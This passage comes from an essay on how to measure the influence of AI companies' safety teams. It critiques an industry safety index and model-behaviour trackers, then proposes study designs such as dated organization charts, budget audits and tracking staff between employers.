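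However, the grades are for whole companies and cover many things that safety teams do not control, including watermarks, military contracts and lobbying. DeepMind's technical and responsibility teams share one grade, and Microsoft is not in the index. The survey asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and count the staff, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed Preparedness among its teams shortly before the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded that team.

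Companies also score higher on the index if they disclose more. The institute relies mostly on public evidence, has to assume that official reports are true, and concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so xAI's failure to respond in 2026 probably lowered its score, whatever its staff were doing. If a safety team wins arguments in private, reviewers have little evidence of it to grade.

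Changes between editions also need careful interpretation. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. The 2026 edition added a ninth company, a new reviewer, and indicators for major incidents and military use, so xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh could reflect both its conduct and the new measures. The grades are also coarse. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades and a C+ in the text for the same score. The report's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI and Google reorganized their teams.

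Some of the reviewers' comments are more useful for this purpose than the ranking. The reviewers recommend that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and say it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. If the institute recorded such facts in every edition, it would build a dated record of who could make which decisions.

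Tests of models have a different gap, which is that they don't show whose work produced the result. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own. The models whose weights anyone can download did worst. A good score might be the work of a safety team, but it might equally come from product engineers who wanted a reliable model.

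### What a better study would record

A better study would start with teams whose fate nobody knows yet. Researchers could choose a date and list every safety team at perhaps twenty developers, using job advertisements, staff profiles and the affiliations on published papers. The list would then include little-known teams as well as famous ones. The researchers would record each team's founding conditions, publish their coding rules, and change neither once they learned the outcomes. For older teams, someone who did not know what had happened to the team could code the founding documents.

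Dated organization charts would settle several arguments in these histories. OpenAI said it began absorbing the Superalignment team weeks before the team's leaders resigned, and monthly charts from 2024 would show whether it did. Charts would also show when a team's head began reporting to someone further from release decisions, a change that companies rarely announce.

Budgets should be listed with the pledges they are supposed to fulfill. For computing power, the useful figures are how much a team requested, how much it received and how much other research groups received in the same quarter. Companies would not publish these numbers, but they might show them to an auditor who reported only the ratios. The same auditor could count how often a team advised delaying a model and record what the executives then did, which would provide the solid evidence that the influence column now lacks.

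Following staff between employers would help separate a team's habits from those of its members. Leike worked on closely related problems at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If all three groups changed direction when Leike arrived and changed back afterward, the continuity came from Leike rather than the teams. People also bring habits from previous employers, or are blamed for doing so. When an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, a co-founder said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). A study that tracked all staff, including those who stayed and those in product groups, could check such claims and would show whether safety staff really leave more often.

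With more teams, the results would depend less on how any one team is coded. Doubling the hypothetical example gives 18 teams, with all eight sponsored teams surviving and two of the ten others. If a second researcher recodes two of the sponsored teams as failures, the one-sided probability is still only about 0.03. Eighteen teams is a realistic number across the industry, provided the researchers don't take half of them from one company.

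The departures of long-serving sponsors and heads would be some of the most informative events to watch for. If Legg left Google DeepMind or Crampton left Microsoft, researchers could compare the team a year later with a description of it written before the departure.
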